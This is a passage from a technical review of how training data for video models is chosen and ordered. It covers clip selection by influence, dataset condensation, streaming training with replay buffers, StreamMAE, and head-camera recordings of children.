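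Mixing clip lengths also helped. Models trained on clips of a single length (two, four or eight seconds) scored between 10.9 and 12.9 dB at that length and below 6 dB at the others. A model trained on an equal mixture of the three scored 12.0 to 12.4 dB at every length. It scored half a decibel lower than the two-second model on two-second clips, but higher than the eight-second model on eight-second clips, even though it had processed 39% less video than the eight-second model.

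Caption errors had a larger effect than most of the mixtures. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced a share of the statements in the captions with wrong ones. The score stayed at about 12.4 dB with 1% of statements wrong but dropped to 6.6 dB with 5% wrong. If a three-letter caption makes about 21 statements, a 5% error rate leaves only a third of such captions completely correct, compared with four fifths at 1%. Leaving statements out did less harm than getting them wrong, although leaving out 70% of them lowered the score to 4.8 dB.

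Some omissions hardly mattered, because captions are redundant too. When the team removed every mention of a letter's direction, the models still produced all directions about equally often, since the start and end positions imply the direction. When they removed colour or size, each model produced some colours or sizes more often than others, and these varied from run to run.

In *VidaForge*, an AI model wrote the captions for all four versions of the pool, and the team has not yet systematically checked their accuracy. If many are wrong, the errors may have limited the generator more than the choice of clips did. V-JEPA 2 never receives captions, so caption errors can't explain why it also did best on the mixed pool.

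### Choosing clips by their influence on the model

Quality filters score a clip without using the model in training. Another approach estimates how much training on a clip would improve the model on chosen examples, called queries. Suppose that one update on clip $n$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,g_n$, where $g_n$ is the clip's gradient and $\eta$ the step size. If $g_q$ is the gradient for the query, the query's loss changes by about

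$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_q^{\top} g_n.$$

Training on a clip whose gradient points in the same direction as the query's lowers the loss on the query. The classical influence function also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but this correction is infeasible to compute for a model with billions of parameters. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and ranks clips by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the query's.

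To find clips that improve movement rather than appearance, the researchers used a tracking program to measure how far each part of the picture moves. They weighted the model's error at each point by that movement before computing gradients. They compressed each gradient to 512 numbers to save storage and measured it at one noise level instead of ten to save compute. Both shortcuts are approximate, and their rankings had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.66 with the fuller versions. The researchers also corrected for clip length, because the uncorrected scores mostly ranked longer clips higher.

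The queries were 50 videos of ten kinds of movement, such as rolling, bouncing and floating. Wu and colleagues picked the 10% of candidate clips that scored well for the most queries and used them to fine-tune two pretrained Wan models. The table gives VBench's "dynamic degree", which measures how much movement the generated videos contain.

| Clips used for fine-tuning | Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters (%) | Wan 2.2, 5 billion parameters (%) |
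|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 |
| All | 42.0 | 45.3 |
| Random tenth | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Tenth with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 |
| Tenth by influence, without movement weighting | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Tenth by influence, with movement weighting | 47.6 | 48.3 |

Fine-tuning on the clips chosen by influence worked better than fine-tuning on the whole candidate set, and much better than fine-tuning on the clips with the most movement. So the amount of movement, which many filters use, is a weak guide to what a model learns about movement from a clip. Seventeen people also compared pairs of generated videos. They preferred the influence-based model in 53% of comparisons and the model fine-tuned on all the clips in 32%.

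More movement doesn't necessarily mean better movement, and the smoothness score hardly changed. The test prompts also covered the same ten kinds of movement as the queries, so the experiment shows that the method can find clips for a chosen purpose, but not that those clips are better in general.

The method also computes a gradient for every candidate clip, which takes about as much compute as one training pass over all of them. That is practical for fine-tuning on a small set, but it would roughly double the compute of a pretraining run that uses each clip once.

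### Why some experiments favour selection and others variety

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the developers had different amounts of spare material. In *VidaForge*, the selected clips beat a random sample of the same size and lost only to a mixed pool twice as large. A developer with far more raw clips than its training budget requires, such as NVIDIA with its billions, can select strictly without repeating any. The VidaForge team started with about 1.2 million clips, enough to fill the whole budget with selected clips shown once each. Because selected clips did better than random ones, this version would probably have beaten the mixed pool, but the team did not train it.

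Work on larger models also supports curating the data. Zheng and colleagues call the report on Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator from 2023, the most comprehensive curation study for video generation. They say its ablations, which are experiments that change one step at a time, show that careful filtering in several stages is decisive for quality. Curated images also did better in the tests for DINOv2, for which Meta had chosen them from a pool about eight times as large.

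A filter's benefit also depends on how harmful the removed material is. Many web captions are wrong, and Gadre and colleagues raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 17 points by filtering captioned images. The clips that failed filtering in *VidaForge* were mostly badly exposed, nearly still or repetitive. They seem to have been less useful for training than other clips, but not harmful.

Narrow selection also works better late in training. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already learned from a broad collection, so a small set of clips could improve one ability without teaching everything else. A model trained from the start on such a narrow set would probably fail outside it, as the model trained only on one-letter scenes did.

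### More frames from each video

Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*, found that a network pretrained on video got better at detecting objects in photographs roughly with the logarithm of the number of video frames. Each doubling of the data adds about the same amount to the score, so going from 0.8 to 1.6 million frames adds about as much as going from 1.6 to 3.2 million. To train the network, a program found moving objects in Flickr videos by comparing how pixels moved, and the network learned to outline those objects from single frames. The team estimated that about 27 million frames would match a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

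The curve from Pathak and colleagues mostly shows the value of adding more videos, rather than taking more frames from each one. The smaller set they describe had 396,000 frames from 50,000 videos and the full set had 1.6 million frames from 205,000 videos, or about eight frames per video in both. They also note that frames from the same video are highly correlated.

In *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of clips and the choice of frames separately. They adapted an image network to robots with about 64,000 pairs of videos in which a person and a robot do the same task. The network learns which frames show the same stage of the task. They then used it in a robot controller and measured how often the controller succeeded at 23 simulated tasks it had not practised.

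| What changed | Amount | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per video | 3 | 11.65 |
| Frames per video | 8 | 17.97 |
| Frames per video | 9 | 18.05 |
| Frames per video | 10 | 18.10 |
| Share of video pairs, 8 frames each | 10% | 12.28 |
| Share of video pairs, 8 frames each | 75% | 16.48 |
| Share of video pairs, 8 frames each | 100% | 17.97 |

Increasing the frames per video from eight to ten added 0.13 points, while using all the video pairs instead of 75% of them added 1.49. Three frames were probably too few to cover a task, since most of the annotated tasks have three or four stages, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and letting go. On average, the action in the human videos starts 32% of the way through, so about one of three evenly spaced frames would show nothing relevant.

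The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret. Nine or ten frames per video didn't fit in the graphics card's memory at the usual batch size, so Zhang and colleagues cut the batch from 20 video pairs to 16. At ten frames per video, each update still used 160 frames from each side of the pairs, but from fewer videos. The smaller batch may have cancelled some of the benefit of the extra frames. The gains are also much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.67 points across three evaluations of the eight-frame network.

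A single task can also change the average a lot. Success at lifting a lid rose from 0% with an earlier method to 84% with the new one, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.9 points between the two methods' averages. The safest conclusion is that eight frames were enough for these short videos and this test. Actions that depend on a brief moment may need more frames.

### Shrinking a video collection to under 1%

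Data set condensation goes further than choosing clips or frames by creating a small artificial training set, meant to train a network as well as the original would. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *VideoCompressa* that most of the redundancy in video collections is between neighbouring frames within a clip, rather than between clips.

Their program first converts each frame into a compact code with a small pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. A second small network scores the reconstructed frames, and the program keeps a few, usually four per clip. A classifier then trains on these frames, and the program uses its errors to adjust the classifier, the frame scorer and the codes. This training changes the codes to make them easier to classify, so the final codes are no longer ordinary recordings.

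The table compares condensed and random sets that take up the same share of the original data, with a small classifier trained on each. Accuracy is top-1 for UCF101 and HMDB51, two collections of short action clips. For the other two datasets, Wang and colleagues say they report top-5 accuracy, which counts a clip as correctly classified if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

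| Collection | Share of data | Random (%) | Condensed (%) | Full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 0.13% | 17.8 | 29.8 | 27.6 |
| HMDB51 | 0.82% | 13.7 | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| Something-Something V2 | 0.72% | 1.3 | 8.2 | 24.1 |
| Something-Something V2 | 2.90% | 3.4 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.17% | 3.8 | 20.0 | 29.8 |

On the two smaller collections, training on less than 1% as much condensed data matched training on the full data. Something-Something V2, where the order of events matters more, needed almost 3%. These percentages must refer to stored data, not the number of clips, since 0.13% of UCF101's 13,320 clips would be 17, too few to cover its 101 categories.

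On Something-Something V2, the network trained on a random 0.72% scored 1.3%, below the 2.9% top-5 accuracy that guessing would give. Either that training failed or the figures for the larger collections are not top-5 accuracies.

The accuracy reached with the full data was also easy to match. The classifier had only three convolutional layers and was trained from scratch, and it misclassified nearly three quarters of the test clips even when trained on all of UCF101. A condensed set can beat the full one here because it suits a weak classifier, even if it contains less information.

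The autoencoder also brings in knowledge from its earlier training. The results depend more on pretraining in a second test, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. On HMDB51, fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data matched fine-tuning on all of it. The paper's abstract gives that fraction as 0.41%, but its results section gives it as 0.21%. Neither percentage includes the much larger collections the model had already learned from.

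Tests of the method's separate parts on HMDB51 suggest that choosing frames with a scoring network adds little over spacing them evenly. Accuracy was 13.5% without any frame selection, 18.6% with four evenly spaced frames per clip, and 19.5% with four frames chosen by the scoring network. The difference between the last two was about one standard deviation. Adding the autoencoder raised accuracy to 20.0%, and training the codes and the scorer together with the classifier raised it to 27.8%. Most of the gain over evenly spaced frames therefore came from the joint training, which rewrote the stored frames. Developers who only choose among real frames can't copy this step.

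## Experiments that train on a video stream in the order it was recorded

In the video experiments described so far, a program could draw clips at random from storage. A robot or a wearable camera receives its frames one after another and may not have room to keep them all. Researchers have therefore also tried streaming training, in which a network learns from frames in the order they were recorded.

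### Why recorded order hurts

Successive updates tend to push the weights in similar directions, because the scene hardly changes from one batch to the next. The network can then adapt heavily to the current street or room before other scenes correct it. When the scene changes, the network may lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Each batch also consists of near-copies. In the earlier example, 256 consecutive frames were equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. Contrastive methods have a further problem because their loss treats the other images in a batch as different things, so it pushes apart the embeddings of two frames of the same wall.

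### Buffers that keep dissimilar frames

The usual remedy is experience replay, which stores past examples in a replay buffer. In *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022) tested replay buffers with SimSiam, a method that trains a network to give two altered views of an image matching embeddings. They evaluated each network by freezing it and training a linear classifier on ImageNet.

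When the images in a stream are unrelated, training with a small buffer of recent images works almost as well as shuffling the full set. On 5 million Flickr photographs, training on each image once gave 14.5% accuracy. Keeping the latest 64,000 images in a buffer, so that the network trained on each image about 40 times, raised accuracy to 41.0%. Making 40 shuffled passes over the full set gave 41.8%.

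Video is harder, because a buffer of recent frames contains mostly near-copies. Purushwalkam and colleagues therefore changed the rule for discarding frames. When a new frame arrives at a full buffer, the program removes the stored frame

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \min_{j\neq i} d(z_i, z_j),$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of frame $i$ and $d$ is the cosine distance. This is the frame with the closest neighbour. If the buffer holds three views of a corridor and one of a kitchen, it gives up a corridor view.

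The researchers tried the rule on streams made from Kinetics, with 16 or 64 consecutive frames from each clip, and on KrishnaCam, a head-camera recording of nine months in a graduate student's life.

| Stream | Buffer size | No buffer (%) | Recent frames (%) | Dissimilar frames (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 16 frames per clip | 64,000 | 17.7 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Kinetics, 64 frames per clip | 64,000 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
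| KrishnaCam | 16,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15.2 | 19.2 |
| KrishnaCam | 64,000 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

On KrishnaCam, the network learned almost nothing when it had no buffer or when the buffer held recent frames. A buffer that kept dissimilar frames recovered most of the score that shuffling gives. However, the stream repeated the recordings ten times, so the network did not learn from a single viewing.

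### One clip at a time

A buffer adds storage and compute. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) mostly trained without one. The network received four frames at a time from a 24-hour stream at 25 frames a second, without batching them with other clips. Depending on the task, it predicted the pixels, depth maps or segmentation maps of four frames a fraction of a second further into the stream.

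They measured performance on the stream during training, which rewards adapting to the current scene, and on held-out video, which rewards general knowledge. For segmentation, they used mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over categories.

Optimisers without momentum did better than the popular Adam family. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. At the usual setting of 0.9, unrelated gradients partly cancel, and their average shrinks to about 23% of the length of a single gradient. Gradients from near-identical frames hardly cancel, so each update moves the parameters more than four times as far. Carreira and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that momentum builds up in a direction that is wrong for the stream as a whole.

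Updating less often also helped on held-out video. The table gives segmentation scores for their larger network, on a stream of indoor scenes.

| Video per update (seconds) | mIoU on the stream | mIoU on held-out video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.457 | 0.251 |
| 0.64 | 0.395 | 0.272 |
| 2.6 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| 10.2 | 0.232 | 0.274 |

With frequent updates, the network learned which objects were in the current room and then predicted them in other rooms too. Averaging gradients over a few seconds reduced this error, but the network also adapted much less.

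The best recipe for training in recorded order scored 0.312 on held-out segmentation, slightly above the 0.302 of a standard recipe trained on the same number of clips in shuffled order, one at a time. But the streaming run also used an optimiser without momentum and started from a network pretrained on shuffled Kinetics clips, while the standard run used Adam and a network pretrained on ImageNet. When Carreira and colleagues applied the streaming recipe to shuffled clips, it scored higher than both, so training in recorded order still lowered performance. The standard recipe reached 0.398 when trained on shuffled batches of 16.

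Pretraining accounted for much of the result. Averaged over two prediction distances, held-out segmentation scores were 0.188 for a network that started with random parameters and 0.313 for the pretrained one. Scores on the stream itself need even more caution, because a program that repeated the most common recent labels without using the input scored 0.547 there, above the trained network's 0.463.

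### One long video, shuffled

Video streams may be hard to learn from because the footage is repetitive, rather than because of its order. Venkataramanan, Rizve and colleagues (2023), in *Is ImageNet worth 1 video?*, collected ten long, uncut videos, nine of them city walks. They removed the problem of order by training networks on clips drawn at random, either from a single walk through Venice or from all ten videos.

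They compared DINO, a standard self-distillation method, with their own extension, DoRA. DoRA uses the network's own attention to find three objects in a frame, then follows them through later frames. One copy of the network sees only those objects and learns to match the other copy's output for the full frame. The scores below come from fine-tuning each network on ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark of varied everyday scenes, and on COCO for object detection.

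| Pretraining data | Images or frames (millions) | Method | ADE20K (mIoU, %) | COCO detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.1 | 28.6 |
| ImageNet | 1.3 | DINO | 33.9 | 39.9 |
| Venice video | 0.2 | DINO | 32.4 | 37.1 |
| Venice video | 0.2 | DoRA | 35.4 | 39.5 |
| All ten videos | 1.5 | DoRA | 36.9 | 40.7 |

DoRA trained on one video of a walk through Venice beat DINO trained on ImageNet at segmentation, the result behind the paper's title. When the same method was trained on each dataset, ImageNet gave better results, by 1.5 points on ADE20K and 2.8 on COCO. The single video is therefore a surprisingly good training set, though not quite as good as ImageNet.

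The ten-video set had 7.5 times as many frames as the single video and, at 100 passes over each set, training took 7.5 times as many updates. The ADE20K score rose by only 1.5 points, and ImageNet accuracy with a frozen network barely changed (45.4% against 45.3%).

### Removing the direction the last updates took

Han and colleagues ran DoRA on the Venice video again, this time in order. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet with DINO. It classified 74.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly by copying the labels of the training images with the closest embeddings. After one ordered pass over the video with a standard optimiser, its accuracy fell to 1.8%.

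Their remedy changes the optimiser. Let $g_t$ be the current gradient and $c_{t-1}$ a running average of earlier ones. The program subtracts the part of $g_t$ that lies along $c_{t-1}$ and updates with what is left:

$$u_t = g_t - \frac{g_t\cdot c_{t-1}}{c_{t-1}\cdot c_{t-1}}\,c_{t-1}.$$

If the two have a cosine similarity $s$, the remainder is $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times as long as $g_t$. At a similarity of 0.99 it is 14% as long, so a nearly repeated batch hardly moves the parameters. At a similarity of 0, as with shuffled data, the remainder equals $g_t$.

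With this optimiser, accuracy after the ordered pass was 51.8%. The optimiser prevented the collapse, but the network was still much worse than before it was trained on the video. When ordered training started from random parameters, accuracy with a linear classifier was 8.2% with this optimiser and 3.5% with the standard one. Both runs were far shorter than the shuffled ones in the table above.

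Han and colleagues also pretrained VideoMAE on collections of short clips, keeping the clips in order in two different ways. Batches "along time" take several consecutive clips from one video before moving to the next. Batches "along videos" take one clip from each of 512 videos, and the next batch takes the following clip from the same videos. They then froze the network and trained a small attention-based classifier to recognise actions in Something-Something V2.

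| Order of clips | Optimiser | Pretrained on Something-Something V2 (%) | Pretrained on Kinetics-400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Standard | 54.9 | 46.3 |
| Shuffled | Orthogonal | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| Along time | Standard | 46.1 | 44.7 |
| Along time | Orthogonal | 48.0 | 46.5 |
| Along videos | Standard | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| Along videos | Orthogonal | 32.6 | 43.6 |

The orthogonal optimiser added about two points in most rows, including one of the shuffled ones, but never closed the gap between ordered and shuffled training on Something-Something V2. The test of training in time order was also mild, since each video in that dataset supplied four clips and a batch of 512 clips still mixed 128 videos.

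### A sample of the whole past

*Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) again uses replay buffers, with a short-term memory for recent frames and a long-term memory that holds a random sample of everything seen so far. The system cuts the recent frames into segments of about three minutes on average, placing the boundaries so that frames within a segment resemble one another. It then trains the model to give frames from the same segment similar representations and frames from different segments dissimilar ones, so near-copies no longer count as different things. If a new segment closely resembles an old one, such as a second visit to the same kitchen, it gets the old one's label.

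The training video came from KrishnaCam (70 hours) and from a camera on one young child's head (221 hours). The two memories together held 50,000 frames. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier for systems built on SimSiam and on SimCLR, a contrastive method.

| Training | Child, SimCLR (%) | Child, SimSiam (%) | KrishnaCam, SimCLR (%) | KrishnaCam, SimSiam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
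| In order, no memory | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Random sample of the past | 23.8 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 14.1 |
| Dissimilar frames | 24.1 | 19.0 | 22.3 | 17.6 |
| Memory Storyboard | 26.9 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| Shuffled | 30.4 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 22.3 |

A random sample of past frames worked far better than the buffers of recent frames that Purushwalkam and colleagues used as their baseline. For SimCLR, it worked about as well as keeping dissimilar frames. This is probably because random sampling spaces the frames out. A random 45,000 frames from the child's 221 hours of video are about 18 seconds apart on average, so few are near-copies. The memory held only 0.27% of the child's frames but recovered most of the accuracy lost by training in recorded order.

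Memory Storyboard beat shuffled training in three of the four columns, but the shuffled runs did not use segment labels, so its advantage may come from the labels rather than the recorded order.

Yang and Ren also varied how many incoming frames entered the short-term memory. Admitting every frame of the child's recordings gave 36.7% accuracy on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy peaked at 39.6% with every eighth frame, or about three a second, and fell to 38.6% with every sixteenth. On KrishnaCam, the best rate was 2.5 frames a second, but results at all the rates were within a point of one another.

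### Similarity within a batch and between batches

A long-term memory buffer works by making a stream look more like shuffled data. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović and colleagues asked which property of recorded order makes a buffer necessary, and aimed to train from random parameters without one.

For this they built WT++, a set of 58 city-walk videos totaling 94.5 hours. It begins with a 12-hour walk through London. Nine of the videos that Venkataramanan and colleagues had collected bring the total to 25 hours, 16 more videos bring it to 50, and another 32 bring it to 94.5. Training uses 3.75 frames per second and moves a window along the stream, so each batch shares almost all its frames with the one before.

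The team measured two kinds of similarity using DINOv2 embeddings. Similarity within a batch is the average over all pairs of frames in it. Similarity between batches is the average similarity of each frame to its closest match in the neighbouring batch. Both are high in ordinary training on London walk footage. To reduce only the similarity within batches, the team shuffled the frames once and then slid the same window along the shuffled sequence. Successive batches still overlapped almost completely, but the frames within each batch came from all over the city.

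They trained masked autoencoders in two sizes on all three versions of the London video.

| Order of frames | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between batches | ADE20K, smaller model (mIoU, %) | ADE20K, larger model (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches | 0.171 | 0.738 | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled once, sliding window | 0.171 | 0.999 | 26.0 | 32.3 |
| Recorded order, sliding window | 0.665 | 1.000 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

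High similarity between batches did not clearly lower the score by itself. The score dropped only when the frames within a batch were also similar, by 6.7 points for the larger model and 2.0 for the smaller one. The same control on ImageNet had the same result, with the larger model reaching 36.5 on the sequence that had been shuffled once and 35.9 with random batches.

Shuffling also spreads every district of London over the whole run, so the network has no chance to forget an early district while it trains on a later one. The control cannot isolate this effect. Averaging the parameters saved at 60% and 100% of the 95-hour run raised the ADE20K score from 36.5 to 37.3, which suggests that the final network had forgotten something the earlier one had learned.

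The result also fits poorly with that of Han and colleagues, whose runs did worst when each batch was varied but successive batches were similar. Those runs lost about 25 points on Something-Something V2 but under 3 on Kinetics, so similarity between batches can't be the full explanation there either. They trained on clips rather than single frames, and every few updates the batch switched to 512 new videos at once. For now, the finding that overlap between batches is harmless is well supported only for masked autoencoders that learn from single images.

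### StreamMAE

Martinović and colleagues chose the masked autoencoder because training in recorded order harmed it least. It reconstructs each frame separately and doesn't need to distinguish between frames. After training on the London video with the contrastive method MoCo v3 and then fine-tuning, the smaller network classified ImageNet images less accurately than one fine-tuned from random parameters (68.7% against 71.9%). Their version of Memory Storyboard scored 21.6 on ADE20K, below the plain masked autoencoder's 23.9, but they had replaced Memory Storyboard's original network with a different type.

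Their system, StreamMAE, leaves the learning task alone and changes what goes into it:

- **Dropping frames.** The window holds 2,048 frames, and each update uses a random quarter of them.
- **Stronger regularisation.** The program randomly changes colours and skips some of the network's layers, which makes it harder to exploit details that stay the same from frame to frame.
- **Cropping in two steps.** It first picks a region of the frame and then takes the usual random crop inside it, so that neighbouring frames yield different views.
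- **Following movement.** Half the time, it draws four candidate regions and picks the one whose pixels changed most since the previous frame.

With the smaller model, dropping frames raised the ADE20K score from 23.2 to 23.9, regularisation raised it to 25.1, and two-step cropping raised it to 26.1. Following movement added nothing on ADE20K but raised the score on Cityscapes, a segmentation test of street scenes, from 62.8 to 63.8. These gains are modest, given that scores varied by 0.1 to 0.6 points between repeated fine-tuning runs. Dropping frames no longer helped with the larger model and longer streams.

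The larger model's main results are below. The depth column gives the error in estimating distances indoors, where lower is better.

| Pretraining | Order | ImageNet (%) | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | ADE20K (mIoU, %) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.5 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 0.881 |
| MAE, 12 hours | Shuffled | 81.2 | 67.8 | 32.9 | 0.675 |
| MAE, 12 hours | Recorded | 80.0 | 58.2 | 26.2 | 0.753 |
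| MAE with orthogonal gradients, 12 hours | Recorded | 80.0 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 0.750 |
| StreamMAE, 12 hours | Recorded | 81.1 | 69.0 | 32.7 | 0.655 |
| StreamMAE, 95 hours | Recorded | 82.0 | 74.0 | 36.5 | 0.584 |

Training in recorded order lowered performance on ADE20K, and StreamMAE recovered nearly all of that drop. It slightly outperformed shuffled training on Cityscapes and depth. However, the shuffled runs used the plain method, and StreamMAE's colour changes and cropping might have improved them too. The results therefore suggest that recorded order need not reduce performance much, but they do not establish that it has no effect.

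Orthogonal gradients helped only a little here because the gradients of successive batches were slightly opposed and left no repeated direction to remove. Carreira and colleagues found momentum harmful when training on one clip at a time, but it was useful in this setting, where turning it off lowered the ADE20K score from 32.7 to 31.8.

### More frames, the same hours again, or new hours

StreamMAE's experiments also allow a direct test of how much of a stream a learner can use. Keeping more frames is one way to get more data from the same 12 hours.

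| Frames per second | Updates | Time covered by the window | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | ADE20K (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 162,000 | 9.1 minutes | 69.0 | 32.7 |
| 7.5 | 324,000 | 4.6 minutes | 66.8 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 648,000 | 2.3 minutes | 65.2 | 30.1 |

Training on four times as many frames, with four times as many updates, made the network worse. This is likely because the window held 2,048 frames at every frame rate, so at the highest rate it covered a quarter as much time and each batch was more uniform. The extra frames contain little new information, but that alone would not lower the score. A window of four times as many frames might have prevented the drop, but it would have used more memory.

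The other options are to repeat the same 12 hours or add different hours. The run in the last row advances the window by two frames per update instead of one, which keeps its compute close to that of the four-pass and 50-hour runs.

| Footage | Passes | Updates | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | ADE20K (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 162,000 | 69.0 | 32.7 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 324,000 | 70.3 | 33.3 |
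| 25 hours | 1 | 335,000 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| 12 hours | 4 | 648,000 | 71.7 | 33.9 |
| 50 hours | 1 | 675,000 | 73.8 | 35.6 |
| 95 hours | 1 | 638,000 | 74.0 | 36.5 |

On ADE20K, a second pass over the 12 hours added 0.6 points, while training on 25 different hours added 2.3. Repetition therefore produced 26% of the gain from new footage at about the same compute. Four passes added 1.2 points, or 41% of the 2.9 points that 50 hours added. On Cityscapes, the shares were 37% for two passes and 56% for four. The ADE20K figure for two passes is the least certain, because a gain of 0.6 points is no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs.

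Repetition gives better results in these figures than the word suggests, because even a "single pass" uses each frame many times. A frame stays in the window for 2,048 updates, and each update uses a quarter of the window, so the network trains on each frame about 512 times, with a different crop and mask each time. A second pass adds about 512 more views of each frame.

Additional hours also bring smaller gains as the stream gets longer. Extending it from 12 to 25 hours added 2.3 points on ADE20K, and extending it to 50 hours added another 0.6. The first gain was probably large because the added footage expanded the stream from London alone to ten cities. The network has seen the last video most recently, so the team tested whether that video explained the improvement. They appended the final video of the 50-hour stream, a walk through Budapest, to the 12-hour stream. The ADE20K score stayed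 at 32.5, so the gain came from the footage in between.

Variety matters less for learning some things, such as the geometry of a scene. In *Unique Lives, Shared World*, Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on shuffled pairs of frames from one person's recordings and tested them on depth and on matching points between two views of a scene. With under 30 minutes of video, varied Kinetics clips gave better results than one person's recordings. With 30 hours from one person's week, the networks nearly matched or beat those trained on 30 hours of Kinetics on two of three tests, and trailed on the third, a collection of varied indoor scans. The recording also has to include a moving viewpoint. Networks trained on an hour from a fixed indoor camera, a street surveillance camera or a screen recording learned almost none of the geometry that the other networks had in common.

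### Frame for frame against ImageNet

At 3.75 frames a second, the 95-hour stream has about 1.28 million frames, almost exactly the number of images in ImageNet. The team also trained plain masked autoencoders on shuffled ImageNet for about as many updates as the 95-hour run. This gave roughly 260 views of each image, compared with 256 of each video frame, so the runs nearly match in both number of pictures and compute.

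| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet (%) | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | ADE20K (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | ImageNet, shuffled | 78.5 | 65.9 | 28.5 |
| Smaller | 95 hours, in order | 78.4 | 68.0 | 29.5 |
| Larger | ImageNet, shuffled | 82.5 | 75.2 | 39.8 |
| Larger | 95 hours, in order | 82.0 | 74.0 | 36.5 |

The smaller model did at least as well after training on frames from city walks as on ImageNet's separate photographs. The larger model did better with ImageNet, most clearly on ADE20K. Starting from random parameters gives a score of 17.5 on ADE20K. Training the larger model on the video raised that score by 19.0 points, about 85% of the 22.3-point gain from ImageNet. This fits the earlier pattern, in which training in recorded order also hurt the larger model more.

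These 1.28 million frames are a small selection from videos that ran at 60 frames a second. The program discarded 15 of every 16 frames before training began. The comparison therefore shows how useful one frame every 0.27 seconds is for training, and it seems this learner would have gained little from the discarded frames.

### Memory, scenes and fine-tuning

StreamMAE needs no long-term buffer, but it holds nine minutes of video in memory at a time. The team tested shorter windows with the larger model on the 50-hour stream, using every frame in the window. The ADE20K score fell from 36.4 with 136 seconds of video per batch to 35.4 with 68 seconds and 34.2 with 34 seconds. The decline was gradual, but even the shortest window is over 200 times as long as the four-frame clips that Carreira and colleagues used.

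The main results also come almost entirely from city walks, and Cityscapes shows city streets. The camera in such videos keeps moving forward through new places, which makes them easier to learn from than video from a camera that stays in one place. To check this, the team trained the larger model on three other streams, each in both shuffled and recorded order.

| Stream | Hours | Shuffled MAE, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | MAE in order, ADE20K (mIoU, %) | StreamMAE in order, ADE20K (mIoU, %) |
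|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking in four kitchens | 18 | 30.7 | 29.3 | 32.0 |
| Dashboard cameras in six cities | 14.5 | 32.3 | 29.1 | 32.6 |
| KrishnaCam | 70 | 34.6 | 32.9 | 34.5 |

StreamMAE matched shuffled training on all three, and recorded order hurt the plain method less than it had on the London walk. Each stream is still made up of many separate recordings, so it contains cuts and scene changes that footage from a camera running all day would not.

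Finally, most of the scores come from fine-tuning, in which the whole network keeps learning from shuffled, labelled images. This hides much of the difference between pretraining methods. On ImageNet, a larger model that starts from random parameters reaches 78.5% after fine-tuning, and all the pretrained versions score within a few points of that. When the team instead froze the network after 12 hours of video and trained only a small classifier on top, the larger model scored 37.3% after plain training in recorded order, 46.4% after shuffled training and 47.1% with StreamMAE. Plain training in recorded order scores lowest of the three on both tests, but it trails shuffled training by about 1 point after fine-tuning and by 9 points with the frozen network.

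## Recordings of what children see, and models trained on them

Most of the streams in these experiments came from adults walking through cities. Young children also learn from a continuous stream of images, much of it seen in one home. Psychologists have recorded part of this stream with head-mounted cameras, so they can measure how repetitive it is and train networks on it.

### The recordings

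Most of the models below use the recordings presented in *SAYCam*, by Sullivan, Mei and colleagues. Three children wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the organisers encouraged families to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time. Published totals range from 472 to about 500 hours, mainly because *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) lists 194 hours for a child known as S, while *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221. Assuming ten waking hours a day, a child is awake for about 7,900 hours between 6 and 32 months, so even S's recordings cover less than 3% of that time.

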